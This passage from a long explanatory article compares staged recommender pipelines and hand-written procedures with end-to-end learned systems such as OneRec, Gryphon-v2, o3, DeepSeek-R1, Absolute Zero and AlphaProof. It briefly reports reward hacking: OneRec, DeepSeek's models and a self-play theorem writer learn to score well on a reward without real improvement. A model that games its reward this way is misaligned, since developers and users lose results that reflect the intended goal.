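Pipelines have stages because a heavy model cannot score every item in time. Kuaishou's model, OneRec (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by generating a short code for each video it recommends, much as a language model generates a word. Every video has a code of three numbers, each with 8,192 possible values, so the codes can distinguish about 550 billion videos while the model chooses among only 8,192 values at each step.

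To produce the codes, a network first turns each video's content into an embedding. Its training also takes into account which videos appeal to the same people. Kuaishou's engineers then group the embeddings into 8,192 clusters, and a video's cluster number becomes its first code. They subtract the cluster's centre from the video's embedding, group the remainders in the same way to get the second code, and repeat the process for the third.

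Suppose an embedding is the single number 7.4 and each level has three cluster centres. At the first level the centres are 0, 5 and 10, so the nearest is 5 and the remainder is 2.4. At the second level they are −2, 0 and 2, so the nearest to 2.4 is 2, which leaves 0.4. At the third level they are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the nearest to 0.4 is 0.5. The three chosen centres add up to 7.5, close to the original. The first code describes the video roughly and the others add detail. Similar videos share their first codes, so the model can apply what it has learned about one video to another, even a new one.

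To make a recommendation, OneRec works as follows:

1. The model receives the user's history. In the first version, this was 256 videos that the user had watched properly or responded to.
2. It gives a probability to every possible first code, then to every second code that could follow, then to every third. The probability of a video is the product of the three:

   p(video | history) = p(c₁ | history) · p(c₂ | history, c₁) · p(c₃ | history, c₁, c₂).

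3. A procedure called beam search keeps the most probable partial codes after each step (128 of them in the first version) and extends only those.
4. The system looks up which videos the finished codes belong to.

The beam matters because the most probable first code does not always lead to the most probable video. Suppose code A has a probability of 0.5 and code B has 0.3, but A's most probable continuation has a probability of 0.3 and B's has 0.8. A program that kept only A would end with a video of probability 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3), while one that kept both codes would find B's video, at 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8).

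Beam search still has a weakness of pipelines, since later steps cannot recover a video whose first code falls outside the beam. In *TGR* (2026), engineers at the Chinese company Tencent measured how much an early error matters, using public data on Amazon beauty products and an older model that always followed the single most probable code. The model got the third code wrong 23 percent of the time when the earlier codes were right, and 99.4 percent of the time when they were wrong. A single model still narrows its choices step by step, but training adjusts all the steps together.

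### Why OneRec needed a reward model

A model that learns only from logs imitates the pipeline that produced them. It also learns something slightly different from what a ranker learns. In the earlier example of two videos, A had 95 percent of all the clicks because the system had shown it far more often. A model trained to generate clicked videos will therefore strongly favour A, even though people who saw B were five times as likely to click. Bayes' theorem gives the relation:

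p(click | item, user) = p(item | click, user) · p(click | user) / p(item | user).

A ranker estimates the left side, and a generator estimates the first term on the right. *UniRec*, a paper on a single-model recommender at the online marketplace Shopee, argues that both put items in the same order. But its derivation omits the denominator, which is how often the system shows the item to the user. The two orders are guaranteed to match only if the system shows the user all items equally often.

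Kuaishou's engineers therefore added a reward model, a second network trained on users' behaviour to predict how they will respond to a suggestion. In the February 2025 version, OneRec generated 128 lists of five videos for a user. The reward model scored the lists, and training made OneRec more likely to generate the best one and less likely to generate the worst. The engineers did this for only 1 percent of the training examples. Raising the share to 5 percent took five times as much computing for little further gain.

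The second version, described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), used reinforcement learning instead. The model generates a group of candidate videos, the reward model gives each one a reward r, and the program calculates the candidate's advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Training raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. For example, rewards of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 give advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

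The reward also became partly learned. The old pipeline combined its predictions using hand-set weights, as Instagram's does. In the new system, a network learns to combine them for each user, although engineers still choose which actions count and how much each matters in the network's training.

OneRec's engineers also had to write extra rewards to fix particular faults. After reinforcement learning, fewer than half of the generated codes belonged to any real video. A bonus for valid codes raised the share to about 95 percent. OneRec also tended to recommend more clips from content farms, which mostly repackage other people's videos. The engineers reduced the reward for such clips whenever they exceeded a chosen share, and their exposure fell by 9.59 percent while watch time held steady. A pipeline would have handled this with a filter or a ranking rule, whereas OneRec's engineers wrote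 it into the objective.

### What Kuaishou's tests found

Deng and colleagues tested the first version on 1 percent of the traffic on Kuaishou's main page. A model with 100 million weights raised total watch time by 0.57 percent over the pipeline, and one with a billion weights raised it by 1.21 percent. Training the larger model with the reward model brought the gain to 1.68 percent. Size and the reward model both seem to have helped, but Deng and colleagues report neither the length of the test nor margins of error. They also acknowledge that the model was weak on interactions such as likes.

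The June test used 5 percent of traffic for a week in two apps, Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite. One group of users got OneRec's own top suggestions. Another group got suggestions that the reward model selected from a larger set of candidates generated by OneRec. The table shows the change relative to the existing pipeline.

| Measure | Kuaishou, OneRec alone | Kuaishou, reward model chooses | Lite, OneRec alone | Lite, reward model chooses |
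|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

OneRec alone changed app time by less than the 0.1 percent that Kuaishou counts as statistically significant, so it only tied with the pipeline on that measure, and it did worse on likes, follows and comments. The tie is still notable because engineers had tuned the pipeline for years. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, OneRec costs about a tenth as much to run. The old pipeline spent more than half of its serving resources on communication and storage, and its ranking model used only 11 percent of its processors' capacity.

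The version with an extra selection step produced the clear win. For deployment, the engineers chose to generate 512 candidates per request. This design again separates retrieval from ranking, though with far fewer parts, and the ranking component also helps train the retrieval component.

An appendix to the report shows that the comparison was also less direct than the headline figures suggest. At busy times, Kuaishou's old system answered some requests with leftover recommendations stored after earlier requests. OneRec took over only these requests, about a quarter of the total, so the test compared fresh recommendations from OneRec with older ones from the pipeline.

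To check how much this mattered, the team gave another 1 percent of users the old pipeline with storage switched off. Against that group, OneRec's advantage in app time shrank from 0.54 to 0.20 percent in the main app and from 1.24 to 0.55 percent in Lite. Likes in Lite were 1.71 percent lower with OneRec. More than half of the original gain in app time seems to have come from freshness. The remaining gain is still above Kuaishou's threshold, and OneRec achieved it while handling only a quarter of the requests.

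Kuaishou has gone further in its local services business, where OneRec raised the value of sales by 21 percent and now handles all requests.

### Later tests in shopping, music and news

Shopee's *UniRec* reports a test from 2026, and three other companies published results that year. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the streaming service Yandex Music. Tencent tested a model called BARGE on a media platform. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site.

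| Test | What the new model replaced | Size and length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopee | The staged pipeline | 20% of traffic per group; length not given | Orders +4.76% |
| Yandex Music | The staged pipeline | 8% of users per group; length not given | Active users +1.41% |
| Tencent | Nothing; it joined the existing retrieval sources | 6% of traffic for two weeks | Reading time +1.70% |
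| 1688 | A traditional recommender | Three equal groups for 15 days | Sales value +25.3% |

Shopee's model took 110 milliseconds to respond, compared with 266 for the pipeline. It uses a user's history to predict the product's category and subcategory in the shop's existing classification, and then generates the product code. In offline tests, adding the category step raised the share of cases in which the right product was among the top 50 from 45.8 to 53.7 percent. Like the threat inputs in Stockfish, this step came from people and helped a learned system.

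At Yandex Music, a single model called Gryphon-v2 replaced more than 15 candidate sources and two ranking models, one light and one heavy. It responds about as fast as the old pipeline did. Gryphon-v2 generates up to 1,200 candidate tracks, then ranks them with a built-in module. Both steps use the same representation of the user's history, so the system processes that history only once.

The module learned from a larger "teacher" model that required too much computation to run for every user. Gryphon-v2's top ten included only 4 percent of the teacher's top ten tracks without the module, and 57 percent with it. The code probabilities were evidently good enough to find suitable tracks but not to rank them.

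For Gryphon-v2, too, recorded data favored the older system, which did worse with live users. On pairs of tracks from the old pipeline's logs, the version of Gryphon-v2 trained for offline comparison ranked 58.9 percent correctly (giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in engagement), while the old ranker managed 61.4 percent. The old ranker had learned from a year of data instead of two weeks, and the pairs came from tracks that the old pipeline had chosen to show. With live users, the new system increased likes by 7.12 percent and reduced the proportion of unfinished tracks by 9.65 percent. The live version also received updates every ten minutes, and Lipkina and colleagues note that the test cannot separate the effect of these updates from that of the ranking module or its training.

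Tencent's engineers were more cautious and replaced their pipeline piece by piece. BARGE supplies about 480 candidates per request to the existing pipeline, which still ranks and filters them. After the two-week test, Tencent introduced BARGE for nearly everyone but kept a small group without it. The gains were larger in this longer comparison, perhaps because the pipeline's ranking models had by then learned from users' reactions to the items BARGE suggested.

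*TGR* also reports that a new ranking model in an otherwise unchanged pipeline raised click-through by 3.57 percent in video recommendations. Meta's sequence model had a larger effect in the same kind of role. Gains of a few percent therefore don't require removing the stages, and some of the single models' success may come simply from newer and larger networks.

The result from 1688 is much larger than the others, but Yi and colleagues do not describe the traditional recommender, which may have been weak. Their paper is mainly about a better way of training a generative recommender that 1688 already used. The new training method raised sales value by 3.4 percent over that existing system, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 6.1 percent. Even with 15 days of data, the margin of error was almost as large as the effect. Shopee's paper gives no confidence interval for its 4.76 percent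 gain in orders, so the precision of that estimate is unknown.

The five-part comparison shows that the two best-documented systems still rely on many human decisions:

| Part | OneRec, June 2025 | Gryphon-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A learned preference score, plus bonuses and penalties that people wrote | The teacher's scores for several kinds of response, combined with fixed weights |
| Inputs | Viewing history, age, gender and other features that people chose | Listening history, track identities and codes |
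| Intermediate steps | Learned, within a three-step code that engineers designed | Learned, within a generator and a ranking module that engineers designed |
| Search procedure | Beam search, then selection by the reward model | Beam search, then the ranking module |
| Training examples | Logged behaviour and the model's own suggestions, scored by the reward model | Logged behaviour and the model's own suggestions, scored by the teacher |

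### Better top results, worse candidate lists

A model that replaces both retrieval and ranking must put the best few items first. If another component will choose among its suggestions, it must also avoid dropping good items from the rest of the list. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, found that a common form of reinforcement learning improves the top of the list but makes the model lose more good items further down.

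They trained generative recommenders on five public sets of Amazon reviews, with catalogues of about 3,500 to 18,000 products. Each model first learned to predict the next product from users' histories and then went through reinforcement learning. The researchers scored the whole catalogue instead of using beam search, so they could see where each user's actual next product ranked. The table gives the results for office products, where the loss was largest. The last column shows a remedy they tested.

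| Next product is among the | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| Top 50 | 25.7% | 24.2% | 26.3% |
| Top 100 | 31.9% | 29.2% | 32.2% |
| Top 500 | 52.8% | 47.7% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved the first ten or so results, which are all that most researchers report. It made results further down the list worse on all five datasets, though by less than a percentage point on three of them. Between 14 and 22 percent of the correct products that had been in the top 500 dropped out.

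The cause is that training can count good recommendations as mistakes. The model generates 16 candidates for each user, but the log records only one next purchase. Training rewards that product and treats the other 15 as wrong, although the user might have been happy with several of them.

Chen and colleagues use black printer ink as an illustration. Suppose it is among the 16 candidates for each of 100 shoppers, and three of them buy it next. In a simplified version of the method, the purchased product gets a reward of 1 and the other 15 get 0, which makes the advantages 3.87 and −0.26. If each shopper's purchase is among the candidates, the ink receives 3 × 3.87 = 11.6 in upward pushes and 97 × 0.26 = 25 in downward ones, so its probability tends to fall. Because one network serves everyone, the probability also falls for similar shoppers who did want ink. Products that the model rarely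 suggests are rarely penalised, so they move ahead of the ink.

Several experiments support this explanation. When the researchers removed the negative advantages, the loss disappeared, but so did the gain at the top. When they kept only the negative advantages, the share of correct products in the top 500 fell by 19 to 21 points. They could also predict from the original model, before any reinforcement learning, which products would attract the most penalties. Office shoppers whose next purchase was one of the most penalised products lost 27 points, while those whose purchase had a positive balance gained about 3.

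Chen and colleagues also proved that the ideal form of the training objective could not cause this harm. If the method used the true probability of every purchase and optimised the objective exactly, it would move one product above another only if the user was more likely to buy the first. The harm comes from learning from a single recorded purchase and a few candidates, with a network shared by all users.

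Their remedy adds one term to the training loss. For each user, the program picks 16 products outside the candidates and penalises the model for changing their scores relative to one another. This kept the gain at the top and restored the candidate list to its original quality, or close to it, on every dataset. Using one model therefore does not necessarily make the candidate list worse, and the study does not show that recommenders need separate stages. The study was also offline, used small catalogues and had no second component to choose among the candidates.

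Kuaishou's live tests show a similar pattern. In one series, reinforcement learning raised time spent in the app by 0.49 percent when OneRec generated 32 candidates, 0.38 percent with 128, and 0.09 percent with 512, the setting Kuaishou chose for deployment. The cause may differ, because Kuaishou's rewards came from a model that scored every candidate. With 512 candidates, the selection step may find good videos without much help from the generator.

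### What a live test can establish

Random assignment makes these tests strong evidence of cause and effect. Users in the two groups differ only by chance, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the system they received. The Yandex Music test therefore supports the claim that Gryphon-v2 as a whole increased listening, but not that removing the stages did so, because the architecture, training method, hardware and freshness of the data may all have changed too. To isolate the effect of the stages, a company would have to test the same models, with the same data and computing budget, once as a single system and once as a pipeline. None of these tests did that. The nearest equivalent is Kuaishou's comparison of OneRec with and without the selection step, in which the version with the step did better.

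Companies also choose the baseline and mostly publish what worked, as they do with attempts to remove hand-written features. These tests therefore cannot show how often single models outperform staged pipelines. One exception, cited by Chen and colleagues, is a team at the shopping site Taobao that found little benefit from reinforcement learning and did not deploy it.

The tests are also short and cover a small part of each service. Tencent's gains grew after the full launch, but other gains could shrink as users get used to the new recommendations. Yandex did not measure whether its model reduced the variety of artists or concentrated listening on fewer tracks, effects that could matter more over years than over weeks.

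Finally, a test can measure only the outcomes a company chooses to track. In one experiment, Kuaishou rewarded OneRec only for the predicted chance that a user would view a video. With 128 candidates, watch time rose 5.22 percent over the old system, but the number of videos viewed fell 15.06 percent. The team did not regard this as a clear improvement and changed the reward. In another experiment, letting the model learn from its own latest suggestions raised the predicted chance of a view by 5.61 percent but time in the app by only 0.04 percent. The engineers attributed the difference to slight reward hacking, meaning the model had learned to score well on the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

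## Hand-written procedures against learned reasoning in language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. For hard problems, engineers often wrote a procedure that split up the problem, collected many attempts from the model and chose among them. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to do much of this within one long answer, trying an approach, checking it and starting again if it fails. Researchers call this written-out reasoning a chain of thought. Most comparisons between the two approaches also use different models, but a few test a single model with and without the hand-written procedure.

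### A programming contest with and without the procedure

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Each problem has several subtasks, and a contestant keeps the best score from all attempts at each subtask. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a system that used hand-written steps. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with o3, a later model that used almost none of those steps.

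OpenAI gave its first reasoning model, o1, extra training on programming and then built the following procedure around it:

1. The system makes a separate version of the problem for each subtask, leaving out the others.
2. The model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also writes programs that generate random test inputs and programs that check whether an input is allowed. The system keeps 256 inputs that at least 75 percent of the checkers accept.
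4. The system runs all the candidates on these inputs and groups those with identical outputs. Correct programs should agree with one another, while wrong ones often fail in different ways.
5. It scores each group with a learned scoring function and subtracts points for failed tests. Engineers tuned the weights on problems from earlier contests.
6. It submits up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down.

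A gold medal required about 360 of 600 points. The scores were as follows:

| System | Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | The procedure above | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | The 50 answers that used the most computation | 395.64 |

The procedure scored 57 points more than choosing programs at random. It still missed many good programs, since o1-ioi scored another 149 points when it could submit every program.

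o3 received each problem whole and wrote only 1,024 programs for it. Its selection rule was still hand-written, but far simpler. During training, o3 had also learned to test its own work. On some problems it wrote a second program that was slow but easy to get right, and compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. Nobody had specified this check, which does part of the job of steps 3 and 4.

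However, o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version that took the IOI test had more recent training data, though its cut-off was still before the contest. OpenAI gives no score for o3 with o1-ioi's procedure added. The comparison shows that a better-trained model could win gold without the procedure, but the procedure might still have helped o3.

The same paper tests the procedure more cleanly on problems from Codeforces, a contest website with a rating scale similar to Elo. Without the procedure, o1-ioi was rated 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised this to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214, so the simplest step supplied 285 of the 407 points gained. o3 reached 2724 without the procedure.

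Engineers still use similar procedures to improve the results of other models, even alongside more training and even at the IOI, where o3 did without one. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs for each subtask in turn. This procedure brought the downloadable model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems, a first for an open model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines extra training with a designed procedure that refines answers over several rounds.

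### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained o3. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with a language model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words), mostly from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek then trained this model, without any worked solutions, in a loop:

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, and an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
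2. It writes 16 responses.
3. A program compares each answer with the known one or, for a programming question, runs the code on tests. It gives a reward for a correct answer and another for the right format.
4. The program calculates each response's advantage within the group, and training uses it in the same way as for OneRec.

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four are correct. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Training reinforces everything in a successful response, including any step where the model checked its work or changed its approach. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, the model has no differences to learn from.

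The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the model's most common answer to each problem over many attempts raised accuracy to 86.7 percent.

The model's responses also grew much longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try alternatives. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek's engineers doubled the maximum response length, and both accuracy and length jumped. The new limit may therefore explain part of the surge, although DeepSeek presents these changes as the model's own development.

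The model had probably also read many examples of such reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, the team repeated the training on a small mathematics model released before o1. The retrained model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, against 7.9 percent for the conventionally trained version. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve the model without examples from a reasoning model, though it still relied on human text.

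DeepSeek tried two methods that would have given the reasoning more structure, and abandoned both. One rewarded each correct step as well as the final answer. It was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. The other used Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position does, and DeepSeek could not train a value network accurate enough to guide the search. Searching with an existing value network did improve the model's answers, but DeepSeek could not use search to improve the model repeatedly, as AlphaZero had. DeepSeek says others might still make these methods work.

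### Why the released model used curated examples

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly on tasks such as open-ended conversation. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another model rewrote more using those as examples, and people checked the results.

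R1 learned first from these examples, then through more reinforcement learning, and then from a second set of about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the first curated examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
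| Chinese mathematics contest (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Quality of general responses (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

Training on the first curated examples made the model much better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the decline in mathematics to the small size of that dataset. Later training recovered the loss on AIME, but R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese contest and the science questions. DeepSeek also warns that R1's lively first-person reasoning mainly reflects its engineers' choices and could lead users to trust it too much.

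No simple rule can check whether a response is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on comparisons between responses. As with OneRec, the language model learned to exploit the reward model. Its reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell, so the engineers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round.

Hand-written guidance can also make a trained model perform worse. Adding worked examples to the prompt, a standard technique with earlier language models, consistently worsened R1's performance, so DeepSeek recommends describing only the problem and the desired format. On Codeforces, by contrast, adding a hand-written procedure to a fixed model helped. This may be because o1-ioi's procedure selected among programs the model had already written, whereas examples in a prompt influence how the model reasons.

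Small models gained more from imitating R1's solutions than from repeating its reinforcement learning. A model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0 percent on AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6 percent after training on R1's output. Stockfish's small network similarly benefits from learning from the output of Leela's network.

### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero wrote its own solutions but still needed questions from people. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write the questions too. The model proposes a short program and an input, and the programming language Python runs the program to get the correct output. From this the system makes three kinds of task. If a program doubles a number and adds 1, the model may have to:

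- predict the output, 7, from the program and the input 3;
- find an input that produces 7; or
- write the program, given pairs such as 3 → 7 and 5 → 11 and a short description.

The same model then tries to solve the task several times. As the solver, it gets a reward for correct answers. As the proposer, it gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. This rule favours tasks that are difficult but possible. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and a task solved in six of eight earns 0.25.

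Zhao and colleagues used Absolute Zero to train a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in code. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, though this training used only programs. Its combined average for mathematics and code was 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written questions. But that model had started from a general model instead of the code model. When Absolute Zero used the general model, it scored 46.8, between two systems trained from the same model on human-written questions (46.3 and 48.6). At this size, problems generated by the model itself seem to have been about as useful as human-written ones.

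Learning to propose tasks also contributed less than the name suggests, and less than the three task types that people chose. The combined average fell by 1.4 points when the researchers trained only the solver, and by 3.5 points when they kept only the first task type.

Absolute Zero differs from self-play in Go in two ways. It started from a model trained on a large amount of human text and code, while AlphaZero started from random play. Practice games of Go also have the same goal as real ones, but training on a difficult programming puzzle may not help a model solve other problems.

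Longer runs show how serious this last difference is. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had one model write theorems for another to prove. When the reward for a theorem depended only on how often the second model could prove it, the first increasingly wrote needlessly complicated statements. Eventually more than 80 percent of its statements had conclusions joined by "or", and they no longer helped the second model with the problems it was supposed to learn to solve.

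Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scored each theorem for relevance and clarity. Progress then continued for 200 rounds, and the estimated ceiling was 7 percent higher than for reinforcement learning without self-play. The 7-billion-weight solver eventually proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-weight model could with four attempts at each. But the method needed human judgement about what makes a good problem, because people had written the Guide's instructions after reading generated theorems and noting their faults.

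Other projects have met similar limits. In *G-Zero* (2026), a third round of self-play failed because the model's answers had become so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidates. *Tool-R0* (2026) found that smaller models often stopped improving after a few rounds. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites research concluding that systems normally collapse if they do not filter their training data well or tie their rewards to something real.

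Some recent results are more encouraging. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) tested three copies of a small model on 889 questions, none of which the original had answered correctly. After one generation of training on tasks they had written themselves, the copies answered between 31 and 38 correctly. After three generations, they answered between 59 and 83. Even the best copy still missed more than 90 percent of the questions. In an earlier version of the experiment, most of the apparent gain had come from getting used to the test's format.

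Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, came closest to AlphaZero's starting point. They began with two random networks and no human text. One network writes programs that produce sequences of data, and the other learns to predict those sequences. With longer training, the predictor also got steadily better at predicting several kinds of natural data it had never seen. Cowsik and colleagues call this an initial proof of concept, and the model is far from being able to solve contest problems.

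### Specialised systems in mathematics

Tree search had not worked for DeepSeek, but it worked for AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Lean plays the role that the rules play in Go. A network takes what remains to be proved, suggests next steps and estimates how long the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search tries out the suggestions. Each step subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score better.

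AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems because mathematics, unlike Go, has no single starting position from which all others follow. A language model translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any valid statement. Its network had also learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and from about 300,000 steps in human proofs.

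For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generates many variations and trains on them before trying again. On a set of past Olympiad problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points over what a long search achieved.

AlphaGeometry 2, also from Google DeepMind, solves geometry problems. A hand-written engine works out everything it can from a diagram using fixed rules. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests extra points to draw. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84 percent of 25 years of geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), compared with 54 percent for the first AlphaGeometry.

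Part of that gain came from engineers extending the first system's formal language by hand, which raised the share of problems it could express from 66 to 88 percent. The share of expressible problems solved also rose, from about 82 to 95 percent. If the newly expressible problems were no harder than the rest, the extended language alone would have raised the share of all problems solved to about 72 percent, more than half of the improvement.

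The neural network's contribution was also smaller than it first seemed. AlphaGeometry's developers had found that hand-written rules for adding points solved only 18 of 30 Olympiad problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine about 20 times faster that solved 25 by adding points at random. Better rules, such as adding a point where three or more lines or circles meet, brought the total to 28. AlphaGeometry's announced total was 25, but Duan and colleagues found an error in one of its proofs, which reduced the total to 24.

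Learned guidance still helped with the hardest problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30, and so did a system described in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024). That system's learned estimate of progress was important in solving the two hardest problems and improved its result by 7.1 percent, which matches a rise from 28 problems to 30.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 IMO, one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

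A year later, general-purpose language models reached gold-medal level while reasoning in ordinary language, and by late 2026 such models had solved famous open problems. They did this without a geometry engine or a tree search over formal proof steps, which is strong evidence that the specialised designs were not necessary. These results do not show how a specialised system would perform with the same computing power and another year of work. A general-purpose model can also have had special preparation. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, for example, used about 26,000 mathematics questions. AlphaProof still has an advantage over reasoning in ordinary language, because Lean accepts only valid proofs.

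### Protein design as a mixed case

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins through reasoning and code, a job that specialised biology models usually do. Laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs attached to their intended targets. The GPT-6 models did part of the work themselves but used specialised models to help supply the proteins' sequences and choose the candidates, so the result doesn't show what they could have done alone.

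OpenAI's products also show that specialisation can still help. Its biology model GPT-Rosalind has access to more than 50 scientific tools and databases. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that the model did better than the general GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in a test of literature review and experiment planning. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the model also led the newer GPT-5.5 on another biology test. Both comparisons came before GPT-6.

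### Who chooses the tasks and the checks

| Part | o1-ioi | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Contest points | Correct answers in a set format | Correct answers, and tasks of useful difficulty | Short proofs that Lean accepts |
| Inputs | Problem text, split by subtask | Question text | Programs, inputs and outputs | The current state of a Lean proof |
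| Intermediate steps | Learned reasoning, then hand-written testing and grouping | Learned reasoning | Learned reasoning on three task types that people chose | Learned choice of Lean proof steps |
| Search procedure | Many samples and a hand-written selection | Only what the model does within its response | Only what the model does within its response | Tree search that engineers designed |
| Training examples | Human text, then programming problems | Human text, then human questions with the model's own solutions | Human text, then its own tasks | Human text and proofs, then translated human problems |

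In all four systems, most of the training text came from people. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during reinforcement learning. Given the length limits, these totaled at most about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of the amount used to train its base model. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, generated all its own training games.

People also decided which tasks the model would practise and how to check its answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct, and it found no dependable automatic check for writing.

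This could limit what such training achieves. In the discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which models excel at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment but still struggle with real work. He considered this unlikely because reinforcement learning already improves performance outside the training tasks. Absolute Zero, which improved at mathematics after practising only on code, is a small example. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said in the same discussion that models' weaker areas, including checking their own work, still hold back research and engineering.

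## Theory of when dividing a task helps learning

Most of the comparisons so far changed more than one thing at once. Theorists can avoid this by inventing simple tasks and varying only the information the learner gets during training. In end-to-end learning it gets only the final result, while in the alternative it also gets the correct results of intermediate steps.

### Parity with and without running totals

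The standard example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A person would keep a running total. For the string 10110, the totals are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means "odd so far", so the answer is odd. Each new total depends on only two bits, the previous total and the next digit. It is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so a network that trains on the running totals has only four cases to learn.

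When a network trains only on final answers, partial progress doesn't reduce its error. Changing any digit flips the answer, so a network that handles 49 of 50 digits correctly and ignores the last does no better than a coin toss. The usual training method calculates the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the weights would reduce the error fastest) and adjusts the weights in that direction. It fails here because no small change helps, so the gradient gives almost no guidance.

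Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied a harder version in which only some digits count and the learner has to find out which. With d digits, there are 2^d possible sets. They proved that, on average over those sets, the squared size of the part of the gradient that depends on the right set is at most

G² / 2^d,

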